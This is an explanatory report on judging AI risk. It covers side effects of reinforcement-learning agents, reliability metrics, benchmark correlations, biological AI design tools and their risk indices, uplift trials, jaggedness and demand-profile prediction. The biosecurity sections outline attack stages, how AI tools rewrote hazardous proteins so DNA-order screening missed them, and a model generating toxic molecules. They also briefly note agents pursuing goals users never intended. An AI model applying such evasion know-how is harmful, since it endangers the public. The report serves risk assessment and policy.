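| Random moves | None | 10% | 0.69 |

More training made the agents more capable but not consistently safer. The agent with the lowest side-effect score passed fewer games than the agent that moved at random, and the random agent did by far the most damage. Both agents were incompetent, so incompetence is a poor guide to how much harm a system will do.

The best-trained PPO agents did the most damage in games where they earned a moderate share of the available reward, and little damage where they earned almost none or nearly all of it. Burden and colleagues suspect that the agents had only partly learned what to do in the moderate-reward games, and may have been stuck in a loop in the games where they earned almost nothing. If that is right, a half-competent system can be more dangerous than one that is much less or much more competent.

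PPO agents that explored more of the board also tended to do more damage, which fits the idea that aimless movement is risky. But a board's layout affected both how far an agent could explore and how much it could destroy, so this is weak evidence that exploration caused the damage. A follow-up paper, *How Sure to Be Safe?*, found that adding a safety policy that took over when the agent's confidence fell below a set level allowed better combinations of safety and performance.

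### Whether capable systems are more reliable

If control improved automatically with capability, there would be little reason to measure it separately. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested this with 15 language models released over about two years. They ran each model five times on every task, which included customer service and research on the web. One of their measures was:

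Consistency = average of (2p − 1)²

Here p is the share of attempts at a task that succeed. An agent scores 1 on a task if it always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Unlike a characteristic curve, this score distinguishes a specialist, which always succeeds at some tasks and always fails at others, from an agent that succeeds half the time at every task.

Accuracy improved much more than overall reliability over the two years. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to approach a task. This is mildly good news for simple systems, but two sets of tasks are limited evidence for a general rule. Rabanser and colleagues also warn that an agent can consistently pursue a goal its user never intended.

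Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, separated consistent mistakes from erratic ones:

Error = bias² + variance

Bias is the part of the error that a model repeats, and variance is the part that changes from one attempt to the next. One measure of a model's "incoherence" is variance's share of the total error. In tests, the longer models spent reasoning or acting, the more incoherent their mistakes became. In one family of models, the larger versions were more coherent on easy questions, but on the hardest ones they stayed about the same or became less coherent.

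A model can become more incoherent without becoming more erratic, because incoherence is the share of its error that comes from variance. Suppose a small model has a squared bias of 6 and a variance of 4, while a larger model has 2 and 3. Incoherence rises from 40 to 60 per cent, although both kinds of error are smaller in the larger model. The results suggest that failures on long, difficult tasks may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a bad goal, but they give less reason to think that such failures will become more common.

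### A checklist of other characteristics

Many things besides capability, generality and control affect safety. *Surveying Safety-relevant AI Characteristics*, a 2019 paper by Hernández-Orallo, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, lists some of them. It covers faults in the design and behaviour of AI systems, but not misuse.

The first part contains characteristics that researchers already connected with safety:

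- Inside the system: whether people can understand its goals, whether it runs for long periods without a reset, whether it has a model of itself, and whether it tends to modify itself.
- Effects of the surroundings on the system: whether it learns from feedback, whether it can reach its own code or reward, whether it can change its inputs and outputs, and whether an operator can stop or correct it.
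- Effects of the system on its surroundings: whether it can act physically, and whether people depend on it to prevent harm.

A simple program that controls a dam could be dangerous even though it has no model of itself, does not plan, and so lacks most of the features that worry people about advanced AI. It runs continuously and moves heavy gates, and the people downstream depend on it for their safety. Listing these properties explains the danger without assigning the program a level of intelligence.

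The second part of the survey is broader and more speculative. It has eight groups: interaction, computation, integration, anticipation, supervision, modification, motivation and achievement. Anticipation, for example, covers what a system can foresee. A program may be excellent at a video game without a model of the game's world, so it cannot foresee that a move will lead to a situation its designers consider dangerous. Integration covers what a system depends on, such as electricity, data or a satellite signal, any of which might fail.

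Hernández-Orallo and colleagues do not claim their list is complete, and acknowledge that it does not fully address performance, autonomy and generality. They also do not weight the characteristics. The survey can help an engineer notice a danger but not determine which of two systems is riskier.

### If abilities rise together

A single score could still be useful if systems that are good at one thing tend to be good at others. In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman found that people who did well on one mental test usually did well on the rest, and he proposed a general factor, *g*, to explain this pattern.

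Language models show a similar pattern. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, compared scores on eight benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI, and found that all 28 pairs were positively correlated. On a set of five benchmarks, one factor accounted for 90 per cent of the variation among 19 models, compared with 40 to 60 per cent in typical studies of people. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports a figure of 75 per cent for a larger sample of 156 models and ten benchmarks. Epoch AI, a research group, found a median correlation of 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories, slightly below the 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category.

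A general-purpose model's overall level of ability is some evidence about its dangers. If the model does poorly on most tests, it is probably also poor at dangerous tasks that nobody has tested. A rising overall score would be a reason to look for new dangers.

However, Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* contrasts two possible explanations for the pattern. In the "deep" explanation, one underlying ability improves everything. In the "contingent" one, companies work on many separate abilities at once because customers want them all. Anthropic's models at the time had a distinctive profile, strong at carrying out tasks on a computer but weaker at vision and advanced mathematics, which Epoch AI treats as slight evidence for the contingent explanation. If that explanation is correct, a developer could improve one dangerous ability without improving the others.

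Some of the agreement between benchmark scores may also come from the choice of models and tests. Newer models are better than older ones at almost everything, which raises the correlations, and many benchmarks may measure much the same thing. Krakauer found that the main factor's share of the variation in scores on four benchmarks fell from 92 to 64 per cent after the arrival of models trained to reason at length. But those figures come from only eight and four models respectively, too few to establish a trend.

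Two abilities can be very strongly correlated across AI systems and still be at very different levels within one system. Suppose that three successive models score 20, 50 and 90 on science, and 5, 15 and 30 on counting objects, where 100 is human level on both. The correlation between the two abilities is above 0.99, but the latest model is close to human level at science and far below it at counting.

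The more serious limitation is that all these studies are about language models. A program that predicts protein structures or steers a missile cannot be given the same tests, and the results give no reason to think that its strength in one task would extend to others. The general factor therefore helps a little in judging an old or very small chatbot, but hardly at all in judging a specialized system. For specialized systems, people have to measure the dangerous ability directly or use newer methods that build a profile of several abilities.

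## Whether a specialised tool can supply what a catastrophe needs

Researchers have studied biological AI tools, such as protein and genome models, more closely than any other specialised systems that might contribute to a catastrophe. Smith, Rose and colleagues call these tools "narrow but highly capable" in *How the UK Government should address the misuse risk*.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that also works on biological dangers, describes in its *Statement on biosecurity risks* how a sophisticated attacker could use specialised AI tools to design a pathogen far more dangerous than any found in nature, then produce and release it. The result could be as bad as COVID-19 or much worse. The tools mainly help with the design, so the risk depends a great deal on how hard it is to produce and release the pathogen.

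### What the tools take in and give out

Biologists write a protein or a piece of DNA as a string of letters, one for each chemical unit. Many biological tools work on these strings, much as a chatbot works on words.

- Prediction tools take in a string and return a structure, as AlphaFold does, or an estimate, such as how a mutation would change what a protein does.
- Protein design tools work in the opposite direction. A scientist specifies what a protein should do, such as stick to a particular target, and the tool proposes proteins that might do it.
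- Genome models can write much longer stretches of DNA. Evo 2 learned from about nine trillion letters of it.

None of these outputs is close to being a dangerous organism. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) distinguishes between predicting a protein's shape, writing a genome, making a living thing from that genome and making a harmful one. A new sequence isn't necessarily dangerous. To cause a pandemic, a pathogen would have to multiply in people, spread easily between them and make them seriously ill.

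In the most striking result so far, researchers used Evo and Evo 2 to write complete genomes for bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of them produced working viruses in the laboratory. The designs followed the pattern of a small, well-understood virus, and they provide little evidence about whether a model could do the same for a virus that infects people. Chan and colleagues know of no published study in which AI designed a new human pathogen and an experiment showed that it worked.

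### How they differ from chatbots

Chatbots and biological tools are likely to help different people. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026) summarises a meeting of more than 50 experts in Washington in June 2025. Several thought chatbots lower the barriers to dangerous biology, because they can explain difficult science to almost anyone. Others were more concerned that specialised tools could allow already skilled people to attempt things they could not do before.

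The usual safeguards for chatbots also work poorly for these tools. A company can train a chatbot to refuse to help with a weapon, because the user has to ask in words. A genome model receives only a sequence, which may look the same whether the user wants a vaccine or a weapon. Bengio and colleagues cite a survey in which only 3 per cent of 375 biological tools had any safeguards.

Some developers try to leave dangerous knowledge out of a model. Evo 2's developers trained it without data on viruses known to infect humans, but other researchers later restored part of the ability it lacked as a result. Their altered model was modestly good at identifying variants of the COVID-19 virus that evade immunity, which is much easier than making such a variant.

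Keeping track of who is building the tools is also harder. *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Zakaria, 2026) notes that many need only modest computing power and public data, so small groups in dozens of countries can make them. Nobody can recall a tool after its developers have released it openly. GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* adds that the amount of computation may be a poor guide to how dangerous a tool is, which is a problem for laws that use it as a measure of risk.

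Many biological tools deserve much less concern. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a paper from the Frontier Model Forum, an AI industry body, largely sets aside tools that only check quality or classify harmless samples. It focuses on tools that help design or improve biological material, especially when AI agents operate them.

### The Global Risk Index

The Global Risk Index is an attempt to work out which of these tools matter most. RAND Europe produced it with the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. Zakaria, who works at RAND Europe, describes four stages:

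1. The researchers defined eight categories of tool, including protein engineering, genome design, vaccine design and predicting the properties of pathogens.
2. They found 1,131 tools, 890 of them by searching the scientific literature and the rest by asking experts and making targeted searches. Chan and colleagues give a slightly lower total of 1,107, from 76 countries.
3. They shortlisted 367 that might be among the most advanced, and from these they picked 57 that covered a range of tasks, technical designs and abilities open to misuse.
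4. They gave each of the 57 a combined score for its potentially harmful abilities, its maturity and how easily people could get hold of it.

| Rating | Number of tools | Share | Recommended response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 13 | 23% | Take action |
| Amber | 15 | 26% | Consider action, case by case |
| Neither | 29 | 51% | No immediate action |

Several of the Red tools could, for example, predict which mutations might help a pandemic pathogen escape immunity. Vaccine designers want the same predictions because they need to know which variants may come next.

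Eight of the 13 Red tools were fully open source, so anyone could download and modify them. Of all 57 tools, 47 had at least one open component. The researchers found no correlation between a tool's potential for misuse and how accessible it was. Drug companies already restrict access to many of their tools and data, according to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), so open tools from universities and research institutes cause more concern.

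The figure of eight in 13 is partly a result of how the tools were scored. Accessibility counted towards a tool's score, so a dangerous tool was less likely to be rated Red if its owners kept it private. The lack of correlation between tools' abilities and their accessibility is stronger evidence of a problem, because it comes from comparing the two directly.

It would also be a mistake to apply the 23 per cent to all 1,107 biological tools, which would give about 250 Red ones, because the researchers deliberately chose the 57 from the most advanced. Manlangit, Sorensen and colleagues point out in *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard* that the index does not name the tools it assessed, so outsiders can't check the individual ratings. There is a good reason to withhold the names, since a public list of the most dangerous tools might help attackers.

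A Red rating on the index means that a tool has an ability someone could misuse and that people can obtain the tool. It doesn't mean that anyone has tried to misuse it or that an attempt would succeed.

The index also assessed a fast-changing field at a single point in time. Developers released almost as many biological tools in 2023 and 2024 as in the previous four years. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* describes a successor that will assess new tools as they appear. Software will eventually search the web for them, and a language model will read their technical descriptions and help experts decide which to examine first. The public will see summaries, while trusted governments will get more detail and early warnings. Developers will be able to enter a model's characteristics and their release plans into a calculator that estimates its risk, but RAND does not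 intend the result as a safety certificate.

In *Risk Thresholds and Policy Responses for AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, RAND researcher Lee (2026) proposes an "if-then" approach, in which policymakers decide in advance how to respond if an assessment finds that a tool has reached a particular level of hazardous ability. About 25 experts who met in Paris in 2025 strongly supported this idea, according to RAND's *Biosecurity governance across uncertain artificial intelligence futures*. They wanted to replace broad hypothetical scenarios with specific, measurable signs of danger.

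A good measure would have to include the skill needed to carry out a design as well as the harm it could do. Suppose one tool proposes a slightly harmful change that a student could make, and another proposes a far deadlier change that only a few laboratories in the world could make. A ranking by severity alone would put the second tool first, although many more people could act on the first tool's proposal.

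### From a design to a mass-casualty event

A biological attack has several stages, and a design tool contributes much more to some of them than to others.

| Stage | What a biological tool can contribute | What people must still supply |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Almost nothing | A motive, organisation and secrecy |
| Design | Possible designs, and predictions of how they would behave | Enough knowledge to ask for the right thing and judge the answer |
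| Obtaining materials | Designs that suppliers may find harder to recognise | Money, equipment and a way past suppliers' checks |
| Making the agent | Very little | A laboratory and practical skill |
| Testing | A shorter list of designs to try | Experiments, and the ability to survive them |
| Production and release | Very little | Facilities, more skills and people willing to take part |

Design is the only stage that the tool mostly carries out itself, and its designs often fail, so somebody has to make and test them. Bengio and colleagues note that such tools can still speed up research, because testing a batch of machine-made designs is much faster than producing designs by hand.

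In a misuse experiment, researchers used a model meant for finding medicines to generate tens of thousands of potentially toxic molecules within hours, including some known poisons. The experiment is often cited as a sign of how powerful such tools are, but it was done only on a computer. It did not show that anyone could make the new molecules, or that they would be as poisonous as the model predicted.

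The effect on suppliers may be more important than it looks in the table. Companies that make DNA to order check each order against a list of known hazards, and this is one of the few points where an outsider can stop an attack. Microsoft researchers found that AI tools could rewrite hazardous proteins so that the screening software often missed them. They warned the people responsible before publishing, and revised software caught many more. The researchers tested whether the software recognised the sequences, not whether the rewritten proteins would still do harm.

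No single product therefore takes an attacker from an idea to an outbreak. An assessment from Harvard's Belfer Center attributes the risk to a combination of AI models, biological data and the means to manufacture what the models design. According to the assessment, the most immediate danger is that chatbots and open biological tools will lower the barriers for inexperienced people.

### Whether laboratory skill is the bottleneck

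Sceptics doubt that the barriers have fallen very far. Much laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which people learn through practice and find hard to write down, such as how to tell that a dish of cells is about to die. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity*, a 2026 essay, argues that AI's scores on computer tests matter less than what a person can do at the bench. If the sceptics are right, better designs will be little help to someone who can't produce them.

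Frosst and Hooker (2024) helped write a review of research on chatbots and biological tools. They found that many studies were speculative or used immature methods, and concluded that AI at the time did not pose an immediate risk.

*The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), a report by the US National Academies, was similarly sceptical, concluding that no available tool could design a new virus from scratch. It said that biologists understand too little about what makes a pathogen spread or cause disease, and have too little good data to train a model on. The 16 bacteriophages soon made the claim about viruses in general look too strong. But the conclusion that matters most for a catastrophe, that AI tools cannot yet design a new pathogen capable of causing a pandemic, has held up so far.

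The best evidence about practical skill comes from a trial in a real laboratory. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience. Half could use the internet, and the other half could also use leading chatbots without some of the usual safety filters. Participants worked alone in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, on tasks that resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus in the trial was harmless.

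Only 4 of the 77 people with chatbots completed the three central tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without them. The chatbot group did better at growing cells (69 per cent succeeded, against 55 per cent), but the difference could have been due to chance. It also got further through the procedures, with a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Both groups said YouTube had helped them more than anything else.

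This supports the sceptics, since about 94 per cent of participants failed even with a fully equipped laboratory, which a real attacker would first have to find. But nine successes are too few for a precise comparison. When Hong and colleagues combined the results from all tasks, they estimated that chatbots made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Chatbots might therefore have slightly reduced the chance of success or more than doubled it. A real attacker might also have more than eight weeks, or colleagues with some training.

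The trial gave nobody a biological design tool, so it provides no direct evidence about how much one would help. It does show that beginners struggle with work that such a tool doesn't do, such as keeping cells alive.

### Whether the bottleneck is weakening

"Uplift" is the usual word for how much more a person can do with an AI system than with the other means available. The evidence for it is much stronger for tasks done on a computer than for laboratory work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports that beginners with chatbots were 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based biology problems as beginners with only the internet. The beginners with chatbots also beat experts on three of the four sets of problems with expert scores. The chatbots often did even better on their own, so the beginners were not using them to their full ability.

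The two studies are compatible because answering a difficult question about an experiment and carrying out the experiment are different skills, and chatbots have improved the first much more than the second. Chan and colleagues reach the same conclusion in their review and warn against comparing uplift figures from such different tests.

However, some failures in the laboratory trial came from bad advice rather than poor technique. The chatbots often suggested the wrong DNA sequences and materials for one of the central tasks, and more accurate models could avoid some of those mistakes. The trial used models from mid-2025, and general-purpose AI has improved a great deal since then.

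Laboratory robots could also ease the bottleneck by doing some of the skilled manual work. In three experiments that Chan and colleagues describe, a robot followed instructions written by an OpenAI model and correctly assembled pieces of DNA. Another robotic system looked after cell cultures about as well as people do. These were routine jobs in well-equipped laboratories, and neither system made a pathogen. An attacker would need access to a suitable robot and would still have to do whatever work it could not.

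Some researchers think the bottleneck was never as severe as sceptics believe. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that existing models can already guide motivated users in developing biological weapons. Chan and colleagues recount an analysis which found that leading models could accurately explain how to recover a live virus from purchased DNA. That is worrying, but the participants in the laboratory trial also had chatbots to advise them, and most still failed.

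The evidence since 2025 therefore suggests that the bottleneck is weakening, though mainly because of chatbots and automation. A better protein-design tool does not by itself make anyone better at laboratory work. The experts at the Washington meeting sensibly advised policymakers not to assume that impressive results on a computer will hold up in practice, or that today's obstacles will last.

### Who could use a better design

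If practical skill remains scarce, people who already have that skill will gain the most from a design tool. A lone beginner might obtain a remarkable design but be unable to use it. An organised group can pool its members' skills and equipment, and someone who works in a legitimate laboratory may already have the materials. Chan and colleagues expect states to gain less in relative terms because they start from a high level, but even a modest gain by a state could matter more.

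An attacker could try to copy an existing pathogen instead of designing a new one, in which case a design tool would add little. The tool would matter most to someone who wanted a pathogen worse than any in nature.

An example with invented numbers illustrates how skill affects the risk. Suppose a skilled group has a 20 per cent chance of making and releasing a natural pathogen that would kill a million people, so the expected toll is 200,000 deaths. A design tool might offer an agent ten times as deadly but halve the chance of success, because new designs often fail. The expected toll would then be 10 per cent of ten million, or one million deaths. For a beginner whose chances were a thousand times smaller, the same tool would raise the expected toll from 200 deaths to 1,000.

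The tool multiplies expected deaths by five in both cases, which adds 800,000 when the group uses it but only 800 when the beginner does. It also raises the worst outcome to ten million deaths, Sotala's threshold for a catastrophic risk. A specialised tool could therefore turn a very large disaster into a global catastrophe without making an attack more likely to succeed.

RAND found that scientists and policymakers lack a good understanding of the greatest harm that advanced AI might make possible in biology. One of the most extreme possibilities is mirror life, organisms built from mirror-image molecules, which immune systems might fail to recognise. No one has made a mirror organism, though scientists think mirror bacteria may be possible within decades. AI could shorten that time, but existing models can predict only a limited amount about mirror-image molecules because there is so little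 data to train them on.

### Accidents in legitimate research

An outbreak could also start by accident. GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance* argues that experts have concentrated too much on deliberate misuse. AI is likely to speed up biological research, increase the amount of it, and bring in more people, including hobbyists and people working in laboratories with few resources. Some of these people may handle dangerous material without proper training or equipment.

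People who want to cure diseases far outnumber those who want to cause them, and they have more of the skills and equipment an attacker would need. A scientist using a design tool to study how a virus might change could create a dangerous version for a good reason and then fail to contain it.

Laboratory accidents are frequent, but most do limited harm. An accident could cause a global catastrophe only if it released a pathogen that spreads easily between people, and most biological research doesn't involve such pathogens. The danger from accidents therefore depends more on how many people use biological tools to make pathogens more transmissible or deadly than on how many use the tools at all.

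## Whether harm can be predicted from an uneven capability profile

Researchers can now predict fairly well which questions a language model will get wrong by comparing the model's abilities with what each question requires. Predicting harm is much harder, because harm also depends on who uses a system, what they connect it to and what untested abilities it has.

### What an average leaves out

An average score counts every mistake equally. Suppose two programs each control a dam and make the right decision on 99 days out of 100. One makes its mistakes on random days, when the reservoir is usually low and little harm follows, while the other makes them only during floods. Their average scores are the same, but the second program is far more likely to cause people to drown.

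An average can also hide a strength, as with the chess program that averages 15 because it scores zero on everything else. That hardly matters with chess, but a regulator who sees the same low score could ignore a system that excels at designing pathogens.

Even within one subject, an average score is a poor guide to whether a model will answer a particular question correctly. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of DeepSeek-R1, a language model that scored 79.8 per cent on a mathematics competition. Someone who knew only that score would have to give the model the same chance of success on the easiest question as on the hardest.

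*Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks* (Prunty, Tešić and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point with a high jumper. Knowing that an athlete has cleared 85 per cent of all attempts doesn't help much to predict the next jump unless we also know how high the bars were. But if we know the athlete can clear two metres, we can predict that a three-metre bar will almost certainly be too high. Prunty and colleagues would rather deploy a weaker AI system that fails predictably than a stronger one that fails unpredictably.

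### The jaggedness index

Morris and colleagues propose measuring how far a model's pattern of strengths and weaknesses differs from the human pattern. People are uneven too, so a model with the same strengths and weaknesses as people counts as smooth. The comparison group can be ordinary adults or experts. Experts are often the better choice for safety questions, because a model that programs better than most adults may still be no use to a professional hacker.

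The calculation has two steps. Each test result becomes a z-score, which is the model's distance from the human average, measured in standard deviations (a measure of how widely human scores vary):

z = (model's score − human average) ÷ human standard deviation

Any z-score above 3 then counts as 3, and any below −3 counts as −3, so that one extraordinary result cannot swamp the rest. These clipped scores form the jaggedness profile. The jaggedness index, J, is their own standard deviation:

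J = √(average of (z − average z)²)

Morris and colleagues work through an example with two of Google's models and two tests. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.20 in a mathematics competition. People averaged 6.24 with a standard deviation of 3.5, so the model's z-score was (13.20 − 6.24) ÷ 3.5, or 1.99. It also solved 41 per cent of a set of visual puzzles, on which people averaged 64.2 per cent with a standard deviation of 22.8, giving it a z-score of −1.02.

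| Model | Mathematics | Visual reasoning | Average z | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.99 | −1.02 | 0.49 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.29 | 0.47 | 1.38 | 0.91 |

With only two scores, J is half the difference between them. The newer model improved on both tests but much more on the puzzles, so its profile became more even and J fell. J can therefore fall as a model becomes more capable, and a lower J does not show that a model is safer. If a model improved by the same amount on every test, J would not change.

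The index also does not depend on which abilities are strong or weak. A system that matches the human average on nine abilities and has a z-score of 3 on the tenth has an index of 0.9, whether the tenth ability is chess or designing pathogens. The index is also 0.9 if the tenth ability is noticing emergencies and the system's z-score is −3.

Clipping also gives identical scores to a specialised tool 3 standard deviations above the human average and one 30 standard deviations above it, although the difference might decide whether a dangerous project was possible. Some specialised tools do things that no unaided person can do, such as writing a working genome from scratch, so there is no human average to compare them with. Morris and colleagues admit that the ceiling is somewhat arbitrary, and that a list of human abilities could lead evaluators to overlook important skills that people lack.

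The index is meant as a summary to use alongside the full profile, which is much more informative. A model that is very persuasive but careless with facts poses a different danger from one that is good at hacking and easy to talk out of its safeguards. A published profile could also correct the common mistake of assuming that a system that does something brilliant must be competent at easier things.

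### Matching abilities to demands

A profile becomes more useful for prediction if tasks have profiles too. Zhou and colleagues developed a method called ADeLe, short for "annotated demand levels", which works in three steps:

1. Rate what each question demands on 18 scales, such as logical reasoning, knowledge of the natural sciences and understanding other people's minds. A rating of 0 means that the question does not need the ability at all, and the top rating is 5 or more.
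2. Give the questions to a model and find, for each scale, the level at which it succeeds half the time. That level is the model's ability.
3. Compare the model's abilities with the demands of a new question.

In effect, the method draws a separate characteristic curve for each ability instead of one for the whole system. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, a model's levels on four abilities are 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a question requires levels of 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model will probably fail because its second ability is two levels too low, and its strength in the third doesn't make up for that.

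The researchers had GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, because rating them by hand would be very slow. On a sample, its ratings agreed closely with those of five people. Two of the 18 scales measure sources of difficulty other than the mental abilities a question requires. One measures how unusual the question is, since a model may have memorised the answer to a common one. The other measures length, since getting ten easy sums right in a single question is harder than getting one right, even though it takes no more skill at arithmetic.

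The method helps to explain why researchers disagreed for years about whether AI models could reason. Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study’s model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026) attributes the disagreement to tests that demanded very different levels of the same abilities. According to Microsoft's *ADeLe*, one model can score above 90 per cent on an undemanding reasoning test and below 15 per cent on a demanding one. A regulator who saw only one of those scores could badly misjudge the model's ability to reason.

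Zhou and colleagues tested the method's predictions on 15 language models. For each model, they trained a simple statistical program to estimate the chance of success from a question's ratings. They checked how often the program gave a higher estimate to a question that the model got right than to one it got wrong. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect predictions would score 1. For comparison, they trained a language model to predict success from the wording of each question.

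| Questions to predict | From demand ratings | From the wording |
|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Tasks left out of training | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Whole benchmarks left out of training | 0.75 | 0.69 |

The ratings' advantage was greatest on the least familiar material, where prediction matters most for safety. But at 0.75, the program would still rank a randomly chosen failure above a randomly chosen success about a quarter of the time on an unfamiliar benchmark.

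*Nature* published the study in April 2026, and Microsoft says its predictions for models such as GPT-4o are about 88 per cent accurate on new tasks. This figure can't be compared directly with the earlier 0.75, because accuracy is a different measure, the share of predictions that turn out to be correct. GPT-4o got 71 per cent of the questions right in the 2025 tests, so predicting success every time would have been 71 per cent accurate. The 2025 paper also gives a figure of 0.88 for GPT-4o, but that is a score for ranking questions from familiar tasks.

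Weak models were harder to predict than GPT-4o. On unfamiliar benchmarks, the method scored 0.83 for GPT-4o but only 0.69 for Babbage-002, a small OpenAI model that answered about a tenth of the questions correctly. The researchers suggest that there were too few very easy questions to show where its abilities ended. Babbage-002 also often repeated a question instead of answering it, apparently at random. This suggests that the behavior of old or very small chatbots may be hard to predict.

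A more basic problem is that ADeLe covers only text tasks, so it can't test specialised systems such as protein models or missiles. The approach would still work if engineers wrote suitable scales. Scales for a driving system might include poor visibility, the number of other road users and how unusual the situation is. A construction closure guarded by patrol cars would rate highly on the last of these, and a low ability on that scale would have been a warning about Waymo's freeway errors.

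### What a job requires

Exam questions are easy to rate because the rater can read them, but few employers have a collection of typical work tasks that anyone could score. Prunty and colleagues tried to solve this problem by asking the people who do the work.

The researchers started with 18 mental abilities relevant to most jobs. Two AI models rated 19,535 test questions on how much of each ability they required. The two models' ratings did not agree for two abilities, so the researchers dropped those and merged the other 16 into eight groups of abilities that tended to occur together. They then tested six systems from Google and OpenAI.

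The six systems had very similar profiles. All were good at factual knowledge, language and understanding people, but weak at planning actions, reasoning about causes and keeping track of objects out of sight. Performance varied more across abilities than across systems. The strongest system, Gemini 3.1 Pro, stood out from the others mainly in planning.

Prunty and colleagues used answers from 410 employees to find out which abilities jobs require. The employees did six kinds of work, from warehouses to customer service. Each chose five important activities, picked the five abilities that mattered most for each, and divided 100 points among those abilities. The answers were similar across jobs. Planning, memory and language scored highest in almost all of them, with smaller differences such as more weight on spatial reasoning in warehouses.

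Combining the two sets of results gave each system a suitability score for each of 18 activities, and Gemini 3.1 Pro came first in all of them. When systems have similarly shaped profiles and jobs have similar needs, a detailed profile adds little to an overall ranking. It would add far more to a comparison between a chess program and a route planner.

The suitability scores have a serious limitation for safety, which Prunty and colleagues acknowledge. The employees rated how important each ability was, not how much of it the job required. In an invented example, warehouse workers give planning 60 points, language 35 and keeping track of hidden objects 5. One system has levels of 5, 5 and 0 on these abilities, and another has 4 on all three. Their weighted averages are 4.75 and 4, so the system that cannot keep track of hidden objects looks more suitable. If the job requires level 2 at that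 ability, the system may drive a forklift into someone who has stepped behind a crate.

This mistake is plausible. The employees seldom chose the ability to keep track of hidden objects, perhaps because people do it without noticing, and the systems were very poor at it. Abilities that every adult has are easy to leave off a list, but a machine may lack them. Prunty and colleagues recommend using the scores only to choose which systems to try out, and they hope to replace the importance ratings with ratings of demand.

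### Harm from success and harm from failure

Knowing exactly when a system would succeed isn't enough to predict when it would do harm, because success can be harmful too. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) divides hazards into competence hazards, where a system effectively does something people don't want, and incompetence hazards, where it fails at something they do want. The paper's method adapts probabilistic risk assessment, which engineers use to estimate how likely a nuclear plant or spacecraft is to suffer a disaster and how bad it would be.

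Simple systems can pose both kinds of hazard. The 737 MAX's MCAS software was an incompetence hazard because it could not detect a false sensor reading. The drug-discovery model that generated toxic molecules was a competence hazard because it was good at the task the researchers gave it. Many of the worst cases combine the two. In the flash crash, the mutual fund's program was good at selling contracts quickly but could not detect how its sales were affecting the price.

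An uneven profile makes dangerous combinations of abilities more likely, because a system can be powerful in one respect and lack the ability that would have made that power safe. An assessor should therefore check combinations of strengths and weaknesses as well as individual strengths. This quickly becomes a lot of work, since a list of 18 abilities contains 153 pairs and 816 groups of three.

Wisakanto and colleagues deal with this partly through "bottleneck analysis". The assessor imagines one feature of a system at the highest level it could plausibly reach, keeps everything else the same and asks what new harm would become possible. The features include abilities, specialised knowledge and access to other systems. For a program that controls one dam, the most revealing change might be to let it control every dam on the river. A single mistake could then flood several towns, even if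 the program were no more likely to make one.

The assessor then traces the steps between the system and the harm, either forwards from an ability to what it could lead to, or backwards from a disaster to what would have to be true for it to happen. Working backwards is particularly useful for specialised systems because it identifies the few abilities worth testing. For example, someone worried about a long blackout can ignore a program's skill at chess.

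Wisakanto and colleagues expect competence hazards to do more damage than failures and to be harder to find, since most tests look for failures. But they are writing about advanced general-purpose AI, and in accidents with simple programs, failures have done most of the harm so far. Their method's estimates of probability and severity are deliberately rough, often no finer than a factor of ten, because they chose to cover many possible harms instead of estimating a few precisely. That is sensible when nobody knows which harm to expect, but the method also depends heavily on the assessor's judgement, so its results are more like organised opinions than measurements.

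### Errors that users cannot see

People might avoid many failures if they could tell when a system was unreliable. In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), the economist Joshua Gans examines what happens when they can't. He compares an AI system to a bridge resting on pylons that users can't see. The pylons are tasks whose answers the system knows, and for tasks in between, it has to guess from the nearest pylons.

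Suppose the bridge alternates between gaps of 2 metres and 8 metres. The average gap is 5 metres. But someone walking across spends only 20 per cent of the distance over short gaps and 80 per cent over long ones, so the average gap they experience is:

0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres

If gaps of more than 6 metres are too dangerous, an inspector who averaged the gaps would approve the bridge, but a sensible walker would refuse to cross it. When the pylons are placed at random, the difference is even larger, and the average gap that users experience is exactly twice the ordinary average.

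The size of the likely error depends on where in a gap a task falls. In Gans's model, the expected squared error is:

Error = (distance to the left pylon × distance to the right pylon) ÷ length of the gap

This is 4 × 4 ÷ 8, or 2, in the middle of an 8-metre gap, but only 0.5 in the middle of a 2-metre gap. Two tasks that look equally easy can therefore have very different risks.

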